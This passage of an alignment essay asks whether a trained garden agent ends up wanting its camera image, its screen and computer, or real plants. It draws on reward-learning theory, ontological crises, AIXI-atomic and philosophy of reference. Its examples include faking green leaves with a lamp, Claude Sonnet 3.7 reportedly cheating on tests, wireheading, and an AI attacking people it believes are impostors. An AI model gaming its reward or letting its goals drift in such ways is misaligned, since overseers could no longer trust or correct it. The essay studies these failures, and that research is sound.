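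Redundancy would favour the plants over the screen if the agent had several senses that did not share equipment. If it had a camera, a soil probe and a microphone on separate circuits, a drought would affect all three, each in a different way, while a broken screen would affect only one. Even then, the theorem would show only that the world model contains a variable for the plants, and an agent can represent soil moisture without having a goal about it.

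### Concepts that come from text

An agent that starts from a language model, as SIMA 2 does, has a concept of plants before it sees its first picture of the garden. Most sentences that mention tomatoes describe actual tomatoes, and comparatively few describe pictures of them. If training favors goals that are short to describe, starting from text should therefore give an environmental goal an initial advantage.

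Two AI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Beren Millidge, debated how much this helps. Taylor had argued in 2023 that an AI would have different concepts from people, partly because some human concepts are mistaken and partly because its mind is built differently. This would make it hard to say what the AI should pursue in its own world model to match what a person pursues in theirs, though Taylor allowed that training on human text might narrow the gap. Millidge replied that language models already understand human values, as people express them in words, very well. On this view, training only has to give those concepts priority, which existing methods seem to do reasonably well.

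Taylor answered that a system can know what people value without caring about it. Another commenter asked why specifying a goal should be hard once a model has the information, since it could be trained on a broad task that requires the concept and then specialised. Taylor replied that people can tell whether a system has washed dishes without breaking them, but asked which task would reward it for reporting its true estimate of human values, given that these are states of mind and nobody can look up the right answer.

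Healthy plants are much more like unbroken dishes than like human values, because someone can walk outside and check them. Millidge's optimism is therefore easier to share for the garden agent than for an AI that is supposed to pursue what humanity wants, as long as someone does check. But Taylor is right that having a concept doesn't determine an agent's goal, and this applies to plants as much as to values.

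Text also describes screens, cameras and rewards. Turner used to argue that reward was unlikely to become an agent's main goal because a network would learn about reward only after other goals had formed. Turner has since dropped that argument for language models, which have read about reward before anyone starts rewarding them. Language makes the picture goal and the machinery goal easier to express too, so its main contribution may be that designers can name the goal they want and train on the name. (Whether a word learned from text alone refers to real plants at all depends on one's theory of reference.)

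### What the rewards strengthen

Turner's essay is best known for its claim about reward, and people often cite it against the idea that agents trained on signals will care about those signals.

In the main example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press changes the robot's network so that what it just did becomes more likely in similar situations. The network was probably computing something about trash at the time, such as "if the trash detector fires near the middle of the view, grab", so the press strengthens that computation. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons and would stop clearing up trash. A robot that wants trash in bins therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

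Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and expects that training usually won't produce one. Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things as for reaching the object. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures whose aim is genetic fitness.

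Similarly, in the behavioural selection model from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, motivations persist if they produce the behaviour that training reinforces. In the garden example, training favours none of the three goals while the image chain is faithful, because all three lead to watering. It starts to favour some over others once they lead to different actions. Suppose the agent can make brown leaves look green by shining its lamp at a certain angle. An agent with a picture goal would do this and one with a garden goal would not, so the picture goal would get more reward and training would strengthen it. If the gardener checked the leaves and marked such episodes down, training would weaken the picture goal instead. Which goal training favours therefore depends on the mistakes in the scoring and on whether the agent ever tries to exploit them, which a designer may not know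 in advance.

If Turner is right, training an agent by reward doesn't make it want reward. The garden agent could still come to want pictures, because it sees the picture at every step but never sees its score. Its network has little reason to compute anything about scores, but it is computing things about the picture every time a reward arrives. On Turner's account, those are the conditions in which a goal forms.

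The account also doesn't imply that the agent's goal is about the world. Turner's sample rule for the robot refers to the middle of its view, which is a position in an image. The equivalent rule for the garden agent would be "if the green area shrinks, open the valve". Rewards would strengthen that rule whether we describe it as looking after leaves or a green area, and the two goals would lead to different behavior only in a situation that training never included.

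Turner later noted that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly and don't plan with a world model. An agent that chooses each action by searching for the plan with the highest predicted score does pursue predicted score. Researchers also disagree about the agents the essay does cover. Turner describes arguing with Yoshua Bengio, who had said in a talk that trained policies maximise reward by default, citing Cohen and colleagues' paper. Olli Järviniemi wrote a favourable review of the essay, retracted it, and then restored it with a clarification. Järviniemi still agrees that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but thinks some forms of it are very likely, giving Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on software tests as an example. Turner thinks that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different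 from wanting the reward number.

### Would people choose the machine?

People learn about the world through their senses, and a drug or an electrode can trigger the brain's reward system directly. If learning from signals always produced goals about signals, people should want only the right experiences. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test of this in 1974. He described a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank and believe it is all real. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. Philosophers used this mainly against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. It also seems to be evidence that people have environmental goals, since they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had.

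People may also refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Suppose that half of people care about reality and half care only about experience, and that 95% of the first group would refuse but only 5% of the second. A refusal is then 19 times as likely to come from the first group. If status quo bias leads 80% of the second group to refuse, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and a refusal is almost no evidence that someone cares about reality.

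In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life had taken place in a machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had only 24 respondents (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), so the 13% was three people.

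De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this reading, adds risk aversion as another explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. The results weaken Nozick's inference. But if attachment to the status quo explained everything, hardly anyone would have chosen to leave the machine for a life they knew nothing about, and about half did.

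*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) describes a larger study, in which first-year marketing and philosophy students each received one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who received Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

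Weijers then wrote a version with less room for bias. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences. He must now choose permanently between the machine and reality, and he will forget having chosen. About 55% of 77 students said the machine would be best for Boris. Support for reality was around 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version. In the later slides, Weijers attributes 16 of these points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making neither life the status quo. This last change accounts for less than a third of the drop, although choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias.

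Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable than his real one, so a student could value reality and still recommend the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland argues that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That seems fair, but with pleasure held equal, even a very slight preference for reality would decide the choice, so the study can't measure how strong the preference is.

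The philosopher Basil Smith objected to De Brigard's survey because respondents would have lost everyone they knew by unplugging. In new surveys, Weijers found that 42% of 140 Americans thought they should enter a machine that offered enhanced versions of their favourite people. The figure was 68% among 101 others, who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. Weijers takes this to mean that reality loses much of its appeal without the people in it. But it is also evidence that people's goals can be about the outside world. The machine supplied experiences of those people in both surveys, so anyone who would refuse it while their real friends were outside, and accept it once they had gone, seems to care about the friends and not only about the experience of having them.

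These surveys also ask what is best for the person choosing, and several tell respondents to ignore the effects on family and society. A parent who wants her children to be safe after her death has a goal about the world that none of her own experiences could satisfy. Her answer to a question about her own well-being would not reflect that goal.

### From people to garden agents

The human case refutes the claim that a learner with only sense data must end up with goals about sense data. It doesn't show how often a trained agent would form goals about the outside world instead. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason the trash robot does, because it conflicts with values they have already learned, such as caring about dogs. But Turner also guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would choose the pleasure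 unless they were very hungry. People therefore seem to have both goals about the outside world and goals about their own experience.

People also have advantages over the garden agent. They can touch a plant, smell it and walk round it as well as look at it, so what they learn about it doesn't all come through one screen. Other people talk to them about plants and correct them when they mistake a plastic one for a real one. The garden agent has one stream of pictures and a score computed from the same pictures. An agent with many sensors and a grounding in language would be more like a person, although its rewards would still come from a scoring system with its own faults.

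*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) notes that people, like trained agents, have to learn from feedback which states of the world to aim at, with few exceptions such as suckling. It adds that people keep learning while they act, whereas an agent stops learning when its training ends. A person who finds out that a treasured friendship was a fraud can therefore come to want different things, but a garden agent that first learns about its camera and screen after training will have to make sense of them with whatever goal it already has.

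## What happens to the goal when the agent learns that machines make its images

Suppose the garden agent's early world model contains only pictures, with green and brown areas and rules such as "green areas shrink if the valve stays shut". Some things don't fit these rules. One dot stays red whatever the rest of the picture does. The whole picture dims for a second whenever the water pump starts. Every Sunday night the picture freezes for an hour and then jumps. The picture-only model needs a separate rule for each oddity, while a model with a screen, a shared power supply and a computer that installs updates explains them all. This second model also predicts that the plants keep drying out while the picture is frozen. The agent predicts better if it switches to the second model, and its ontology then contains gardens, cameras and screens.

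Its goal may still be about green areas, though. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. The agent has replaced the model in which its goal made sense, and it can't plan until it has worked out what the goal means in the new one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, that definition no longer applies to anything in its model.

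A goal about observations avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. An agent with a goal about pictures could therefore learn how cameras and screens work without having to reinterpret its goal. But de Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, because designers care about the agent's effects on the world, and the agent may manipulate any signal used to represent those effects.

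### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's method works on finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model, $O_0$, has a utility function $U$, which assigns every state a number for how good it is. The agent now believes a new model, $O_1$, but $U$ is not defined on the new model's states.

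The first step is to translate states. A map $\phi$ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, which amounts to asking which old state the agent would have thought it was in. Utility then carries across as an average:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s')$$

Here $s$ is a new state and $s'$ runs over the old ones.

The hard part is choosing $\phi$. De Blanc also defines a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ even though it may not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the agent will observe. The method picks the pair of maps that minimises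 the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D\!\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\right) + D\!\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\right) + \sum_x D\!\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\right) + D\!\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\right)$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total.

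De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes that the corridor has four squares, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

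That goal was easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The same map gives utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth of the five squares and value the middle one about half as much. Someone who had meant "two squares from the left end" would want the agent on the middle square, but the old goal doesn't specify whether that was the intended meaning.

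De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges its limits. It covers only finite state models and is too slow for large ones, and the program found several solutions depending on where it started. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change, so it would not work for a garden agent that received a second camera.

The garden example shows a further problem, which is that the agent can end up valuing a state in which the plants are dead. Suppose the old model has two states, "healthy", which always gives a green picture, and "wilted", which always gives a brown one. The new model distinguishes whether the plants are alive and whether the computer is running or stuck on a green frame. If the plants are dead and the computer is stuck, the agent sees a green picture. If $\phi$ translated this state as "wilted", the old model would predict a brown picture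 with certainty, and the mismatch would be infinite. Translating it as "healthy" matches the observation perfectly, so the agent gives this state the highest value, or close to it.

The names of the old states, "healthy" and "wilted", don't affect the result, because the method is designed to ignore labels and use only the structure of the two models. A model with the states "green" and "brown" would have had the same structure, so an agent whose two states stood for plants and one whose two states stood for pictures would both end up with something very like a picture goal. The result could be better if the old model already had a state for plants that are rotting but still look green. $\phi$ could then map the dead plants to that more suitable state, which would get a low score under the goal.

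An agent with no method might do worse. According to the wiki entry *ontological crisis*, a very capable AI might keep using its old preferences, which could be catastrophic, or it might lose its ability to make sense of the world and so pose no threat.

### A diamond maximizer that believes in a giant computer

In a thought experiment about diamonds, an agent's goal ends up in the world of a machine. The agent is based on AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined as an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes whichever action has the highest predicted reward. Suppose its designers want it to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A program can predict webcam images perfectly without containing anything the designers could recognise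 as a quantity of diamond, so they have nothing to count. Asking for pictures of diamonds wouldn't work either, because AIXI could fake them.

The designers in the story know about atoms but not what is inside them. They restrict the agent to hypotheses that are simulated universes of atoms, each with up to $10^{100}$ particles. In any such universe they can count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and this count is the agent's utility. The new agent is called AIXI-atomic.

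AIXI-atomic then sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. The sensible response would be to redefine "carbon atom" as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, but no hypothesis it can consider contains protons. The simplest atomic universe that fits the results is probably one in which an enormous computer, built out of indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the output to AIXI-atomic's webcam. The agent concludes that everything it has ever seen is a simulation. It treats a diamond in front of the webcam as data and cares only about carbon in the universe that contains the computer. No one knows what it would do next.

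Letting the agent consider other kinds of universe wouldn't be enough to fix this. Suppose it does so, but its utility function finds no basic carbon atoms in a universe of quarks and returns 0. If $p$ is the probability that the universe is atomic after all, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$E[U \mid a] = p \cdot E[\text{diamond} \mid \text{atomic}, a] + (1-p) \cdot 0$$

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice, even if $p$ is one in a trillion. The agent could be practically certain that it lives in a universe of quarks and still act entirely for the sake of the giant computer's universe.

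The AIXI-atomic example is the closest published argument to the one about screens. In both, an agent decides that a machine produces everything it has dealt with, and its goal moves to the level of the machine. The largest difference is that AIXI-atomic's machine doesn't exist. The agent believes in it because the designers left the true hypothesis out of those it can consider. They could fix this by giving the agent a wider range of hypotheses and a rule for finding carbon in each. The garden agent's screen is real, so better reasoning only makes the agent surer of it.

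Unlike an agent with a substrate goal, AIXI-atomic would not care about keeping the giant computer running, and would presumably want it broken up for its carbon. The AIXI-atomic example shows how a goal can stop referring to the things its designers had in mind, but gives no reason to think the goal would refer to screens instead. The garden agent also has access to its own machinery, which matters a good deal for what it might do.

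A realistic agent would model a garden at several levels rather than atom by atom, using leaves for gardening and molecules for chemistry. This may help, because a goal attached to the upper level (such as "that sparkly hard stuff" for diamond) could stay there while the agent revised the lower ones. There would still be borderline cases. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether heavier carbon atoms count, and a garden agent might have to decide whether moss growing over dead tomatoes counts as healthy plants. Problems could also start long before any major discovery, since a learner that reorganises its internal representation to save computing time can break a link that its designers made by hand.

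### When the goal has nothing to attach to

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, used the phrase "value binding" when discussing a more drastic discovery. Another writer had argued that some set of observations could make any well-behaved AI misaligned from a human point of view. Gillen replied that learning a fact, even that someone has been manipulating you, shouldn't change what you ultimately value. But if you learned that a malicious demon had produced everything you ever observed, and that nothing you cared about exists, your values would bind to nothing in the actual world. Gillen thought doing nothing would be a good default for an AI in that position, and that a value-binding algorithm with this result didn't seem very hard to build, though it might not be trivial.

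The other writer answered with a case in which the values do bind, but to the wrong things. Suppose an AI that cares about human welfare comes to believe that all the people it meets are aliens in human suits, who are tormenting the real humans somewhere out of sight. It would attack the people it meets for the sake of human welfare. Gillen treated this as a separate problem. If the belief is false, the fault lies in how the AI forms beliefs. If it is true, the AI may be acting in humanity's interest, but designers might still want it to shut down in such extreme circumstances, in case it has made a mistake. The other writer doubted that anyone could build a trigger for this that wouldn't also go off whenever the AI did original research. For the garden agent, finding out that its whole world reaches it through a screen is about as radical a discovery as it will ever make. The discovery is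 also true and harmless, but a sensitive trigger would shut the agent down when it came to understand its camera.

An agent whose goal binds to nothing won't necessarily do nothing, so inaction also has to be designed in. If every outcome is worth the same, the agent has no reason to prefer inaction to anything else. It will also rarely be completely certain that its goal binds to nothing. Suppose the garden agent wants physical plants and becomes 99.9% sure that its garden exists only inside a program like Genie 4. By the same arithmetic as for AIXI-atomic, its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.1%. It would probably keep watering, which is fine, but it might instead put all its effort into finding a way to some real plants.

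### Whether a capable agent would rebind correctly by itself

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that AI systems able to automate large scientific projects would pursue unintended goals if people built them with current methods. In the discussion of the report, a commenter suggested adding the rebinding of goals to its list of ways goals can be unstable, and split rebinding into two problems.

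The first problem is that correct rebinding might not happen by default. An AI that valued warmth might learn that there are only moving particles, conclude that warmth doesn't really exist, and drop the value. The commenter guessed that a sufficiently intelligent and reflective AI would see how the old concept corresponds to the new one, but might have lost some of its values before then. The second problem is that some concepts have no single obvious counterpart. "Tree" probably has one, but an AI that found several brain processes that go with happiness might choose a different one from the one people would choose. The person who replied agreed that ontological crises can make goals unstable but wasn't sure that rebinding to the new ontology was the right approach, and blamed this on not understanding in enough detail how a world model works or should work.

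Healthy plants are much closer to trees than to happiness, so the garden agent mainly has the first problem. People seem to cope with that problem. Physics students don't usually lose their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. One explanation is that they never translate anything, but keep their everyday ontology of apples and friends, with their values attached to it, and turn to physics only when they need it. But people who gain or lose a belief in God sometimes change what they live for. People may also decide afterwards which of their values were the "true" ones, in which case they would naturally find that they had kept them.

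Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that ontological crises might be the same problem as bad behaviour outside the training environment. In both cases, an AI has learned to respond to regular features of its world that are no longer there, either because it has realised they were something else or because it has moved to a place without them. Both would then be failures to extrapolate from limited training data. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong puts the two on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end. De Blanc had ended with a similar suggestion, that one could use a single model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest.

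The suggestion fits the garden well. "Green picture" was one state in the old model, but the new model splits it into several, such as live plants on a working screen, dead plants behind a stuck frame, and a recording. The training record has plenty of examples of the first and perhaps none of the others. This is true whether the agent meets a stuck frame or only works out that there could be one, but the two situations may call for different precautions. Designers can make stuck frames rarer by buying a better computer, but the agent can still revise its model when all the equipment works.

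One reply to Armstrong's suggestion was that an agent could resolve an ontological crisis by keeping its labelled examples and using them to redefine its terms, because the old features still exist and only need to be computed differently. In a new environment, it might lack the data. This method would work for a concept that the examples determine, but the garden agent's examples don't determine one. Its new model has separate concepts of plant, screen and picture, and all three fit the scores from its 10,000 faithful episodes equally well.

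The theory of natural latents has a similar limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open question whether two models that make identical predictions must have concepts that translate into one another, and describes natural latents as a first answer. Wentworth and Lorell hope their conditions will show when a scientific concept is sure to survive into later theories. The garden agent's two models disagree about Sunday nights, but the theorem requires them to agree only on the observations in question, which could be two pictures from an ordinary afternoon. Even if the old goal used something the agent could work out from either picture, the theorem would guarantee only that the new model still contains that information. The agent might not take it to be a fact about leaves.

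### Four things the goal could bind to

**The goal may end up being about the picture.** This happens if the goal was about observations from the start, because such a goal survives any change of model. It can also happen to a goal that was about something else, if the agent translates its old states by matching them to new states that look the same. De Blanc's method largely does this in the two-state garden.

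For the goal to remain about the garden, the world model must have had a variable for the plants, separate from how they looked, before the agent learned that machines make its images. The goal must also have depended on that variable. The discovery then only fills in the steps between the plants and the picture, much as a person can learn about lenses and optic nerves and still want tomatoes. An agent built like Dreamer 4 has a better chance of meeting the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on what training happened to strengthen.

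The agent might come to care about the machinery if, for example, its old model treated the picture as a single lasting object that is always in the same place and that the agent can change by opening a valve. If the agent then looks for whatever in the new model best fits that description, the screen is a strong candidate, because it is one object, stays put, and directly controls what the agent sees. The image at the agent's input fits less well because it is gone in a fraction of a second, and so do the plants, which are many separate things that come and go with the seasons. But the agent would have to be clever enough to discover screens while its goal still depended on a very crude idea of what it had been looking at. That could happen if the goal formed early and never changed.

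The goal could also bind to the computer if there is no physical garden. If the agent has only ever tended a generated world, the only physical things that correspond to its tomatoes are states of a computer, so a goal that has to bind to something physical would have to bind to those. On views like those of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and David Chalmers, the agent's concept of a tomato may have referred to something in the computer all along.

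The goal ends up referring to **nothing** if the agent insists on finding exactly what its old model described. It might have wanted green areas as basic ingredients of the world, but the new model has only light from a panel. Or it might have wanted physical plants and found out that they were generated. Whether it then stops, carries on as before or does something stranger depends on its default behavior and on how much probability it still gives to the old model.

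For an agent with a camera pointed at a real garden, the picture and the garden seem the most likely of the four candidates, because the first way of binding to the machinery needs an odd combination of a good world model and a primitive goal. The machinery is a much more plausible candidate for an agent that grew up in a generated world. If training is still going on when the agent learns that machines make its images, the scores for its frozen Sunday nights could still change the goal.

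## What a concept learned only from images refers to

An agent that wants healthy tomatoes has a goal about whatever its concept of a tomato refers to. When the agent discovers the machinery that produces its images, that goal might bind to the picture, the garden, the equipment or nothing. But the concept presumably referred to something before the discovery too. If it referred to something in a computer all along, the agent would learn what its goal had been about, but the goal wouldn't change.

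### A brain in a vat and its trees

In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. It seems to see trees, and it has a word, "tree", for what it sees. But Putnam held that a word can refer to a thing only if the right sort of causal connection links the thing to the word's user, and no tree has ever affected this brain. Its word "tree" therefore doesn't refer to trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* lists three things that Putnam thought it might refer to instead:

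- trees "in the image", which probably means in the brain's succession of experiences
- the electrical impulses that stimulate the brain and cause those experiences
- the features of the computer program that cause the impulses

Putnam's list of what the brain's words might mean also gives three accounts of what the brain might want. Suppose it wants more trees. On the first reading, this is a sensory goal, and on the second, it is a goal about the signal arriving at the brain. On the third, it is a substrate goal, so an engineer could satisfy it by adding tree features to the program, but planting a real forest would achieve nothing. Cutting the cable to the brain would stop the impulses and the experiences but leave the program's trees in place, so only the third goal could still be satisfied. Playing recorded impulses into the brain with the program switched off could satisfy the first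 two goals but not the third.

This is a much simpler route to a substrate goal than an ontological crisis. A garden agent that has only tended a generated world could have a goal about a computer from the start of training, without confusing plants with screens or changing its beliefs. But the goal would be about the program's tomatoes, and a screen would matter only as a way to see them.

### Tomatoes that consist of bits

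Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reached a conclusion close to Putnam's but considered the causal theory too loose to establish it. The theory requires a causal connection but doesn't specify what kind is enough. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. The word had many causal connections to real fires, but it refers to nothing. Someone could argue that the word "tree", as used by a brain in a vat, also refers to nothing.

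Chalmers instead considers what people should conclude if they found out that they had always lived in a simulation. This would amount to discovering that computation underlies physical processes, that minds lie outside physical space and time but interact with what is in it, and that beings outside space and time created the physical world and designed the computation as a simulation. Even together, these discoveries would give no one a reason to stop believing in tables. If computation underlies electrons, electrons still exist, and people have learned something surprising about them, as they did from quantum mechanics. A lifelong inhabitant of a simulation who thinks "I have hair" is therefore right. The hair is virtual hair, an object made of bits, and this is what the inhabitant's word "hair" has always referred to.

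Chalmers answers the common objection that a simulation of a thing is not the thing by arguing that our ordinary beliefs about the world mostly concern its causal structure, which a good enough simulation shares. Virtual germs, for example, really do cause virtual disease in the computer. His later book, *Reality+*, develops this into a general view. In *Précis of Reality+*, he explains that photons are whatever plays the photon role, and that if we live in a simulation, digital entities play it. *Reality+* also compares a simulated Earth to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet from an earlier paper by Putnam. The liquid in Twin Earth's lakes looks just like water but has a different chemical composition, and the word "water" there refers to that liquid.

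David Leech Anderson also takes virtual objects seriously but doesn't describe them this way. He argues that statements about them are true under roughly the conditions in which one could verify them, and that the objects are no less real for depending on minds. On his view, an agent's goal about virtual tomatoes would be much closer to a picture goal than to a goal about a computer.

If Chalmers is right, an agent raised in a generated garden wants healthy virtual tomatoes, which are real objects in a computer. It need not care about the details of the machinery, just as people want chairs but hardly anyone wants the quantum wavefunction that chairs ultimately consist of. Chalmers thinks there may be no exact part of the wavefunction that is the chair. There may likewise be no exact set of bits that is the tomato. Chalmers also holds that how a computer carries out a computation makes no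 difference to whether the objects exist. An agent with this goal would therefore need some computer to be running, but could accept its garden moving to a different one.

On Putnam's theory, if the agent's concept of a screen came from screens in its generated world, the concept refers to virtual screens, so the agent may seem unable to think about the real one. Putnam used this kind of reasoning to argue that a brain in a vat can't truly think "I am a brain in a vat". Chalmers answers that some concepts, including those of a cause and a computer, don't depend on samples from one's surroundings in this way. The agent could still correctly think "a computer outside my world produces everything I see".

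### Real gardens and generated ones

Suppose two copies of the garden agent learn from identical image streams. The first agent's images come from a camera filming real tomatoes, and the second's come from a program, with no garden involved. On both Putnam's and Chalmers's views, the first agent's concept can refer to plants, while the second's refers to something in the program, even though the two agents are internally identical.

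What a concept refers to also depends on the agent's past. Chalmers considers a person who was hooked up to a simulation yesterday and now believes he is in a casino in Las Vegas. His belief is false because his concept of Las Vegas still refers to the city in the world where he has spent most of his life. Similarly, if someone secretly replaced the first agent's camera feed with a generated one, its belief that the tomatoes were thriving could be false even if they looked green in the new feed.

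The reverse case may be more common, since developers want to use generated worlds to train robots. An agent trained on virtual tomatoes might start work in a real greenhouse. Its concept of a tomato refers to the virtual ones, so strictly speaking the greenhouse contains only lookalikes. Chalmers also describes a part of a concept's meaning that doesn't depend on the surroundings, which for water is roughly "the watery-looking stuff". If the agent's goal were based on this part of the meaning, it would accept the real tomatoes. But it would also accept virtual ones if it returned to the generated world, so its designers couldn't rely on it to prefer the greenhouse.

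A generated world may not contain anything for the concept to refer to. In the full version of Chalmers's example, the simulation keeps track of every particle. Chalmers also allows for simpler versions that track only large objects, or that add places as somebody visits them, and thinks many beliefs about nearby things would still be true in them. The one clear exception is when experiences are random and uncaused, so that different experiences of one object have no common source. In a conventional video game, the concept could refer to a stored plant. But Genie 4's scenes stay consistent only briefly, so a tomato that the agent comes back to later may be newly generated. The agent's general concept of a tomato could perhaps refer to something in the network that generates tomatoes, but there may be nothing for "the tomato I watered earlier" to refer to.

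If the generator learned from videos of real gardens, a causal path also leads from real tomatoes to the agent's pictures. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether that path is good enough for the agent's concept to refer to real tomatoes, which is the weakness Chalmers found in the causal theory.

Words offer another way to refer to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model can refer to the mathematician Peano by using his name, as long as it belongs to a community that uses the name for him. By the same reasoning, an agent that learned "tomato" from human text could refer to real tomatoes without having seen any. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do, a condition that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the milder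 criticism that a history inherited from training data connects a model's words to earlier human uses but doesn't fully explain what reference is. The garden agent has never read anything, so it has no community to borrow words from.

### What a frog's detector is about

Even with a real garden in front of the camera, a causal connection doesn't determine what the agent's concept refers to, because the agent is causally connected to every link in the chain that produces the image. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the same difficulty for anything that sees a dog. Light reflects from the dog, forms a pattern on the retina and sets off activity in the brain, and it is unclear why that activity should represent the dog rather than the light or the pattern. They also argue that similar internal structure in two networks can't show what either network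 represents, though some researchers take it as a sign that both are converging on reality.

Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, usually what evolution or learning selected it to do. The standard example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. A state in its visual system triggers the tongue, and philosophers disagree about whether this state represents a fly, food or a moving speck. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates this dispute from the distality problem, which is the problem of explaining why the state should represent anything in front of the frog rather than the pattern on its retina. Selection favoured frogs that responded to flies, but it equally favoured frogs that responded to fly-shaped retinal patterns, because frogs respond to flies by responding to those patterns.

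The philosopher Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the state. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, whatever the pattern on their retinas, so the state means that food is there. By the same test, what made the garden agent's watering successful in training seems to be a green picture, because the score depended on nothing else. The agent got full marks even on the night when the plants froze while the picture was stuck on an earlier frame.

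Fred Dretske's answer relies on there being several ways to detect the same thing. Suppose either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can trigger the same internal state in a kangaroo rat. It would be arbitrary to say that the state is about the sight rather than the sound, or the reverse, so Dretske takes it to be about the snake, which is common to both. One could still say that the state is about "this sight or that sound". Dretske therefore adds that the animal must be able to learn new signs, such as a smell, so that no fixed list covers everything that could trigger the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), philosophers still dispute whether learning solves the problem. Requiring learning also seems to imply that inborn perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, which is hard to accept.

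Dretske's account is fairly encouraging for the garden agent. A thirsty tomato may show itself in drooping leaves, pale soil or curled edges, and the agent can learn further signs during training. The plant accounts for all of these signs, while no single pattern on the screen does. When training ends, however, the agent may stop learning new signs, and a long but fixed list of patterns would then cover every case. Garson's defence of Dretske would help here, because it holds that the learning mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs it picks up, so no particular list ever gives the content of the agent's state. If the garden were generated by a program that stored a tomato, the same reasoning would make the state about that stored tomato.

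Karen Neander's answer doesn't need learning. Let $R$ be the internal state, $C$ the distant thing and $Q$ something nearer in the chain, such as the retinal pattern. Then $R$ is about $C$ and not $Q$ if

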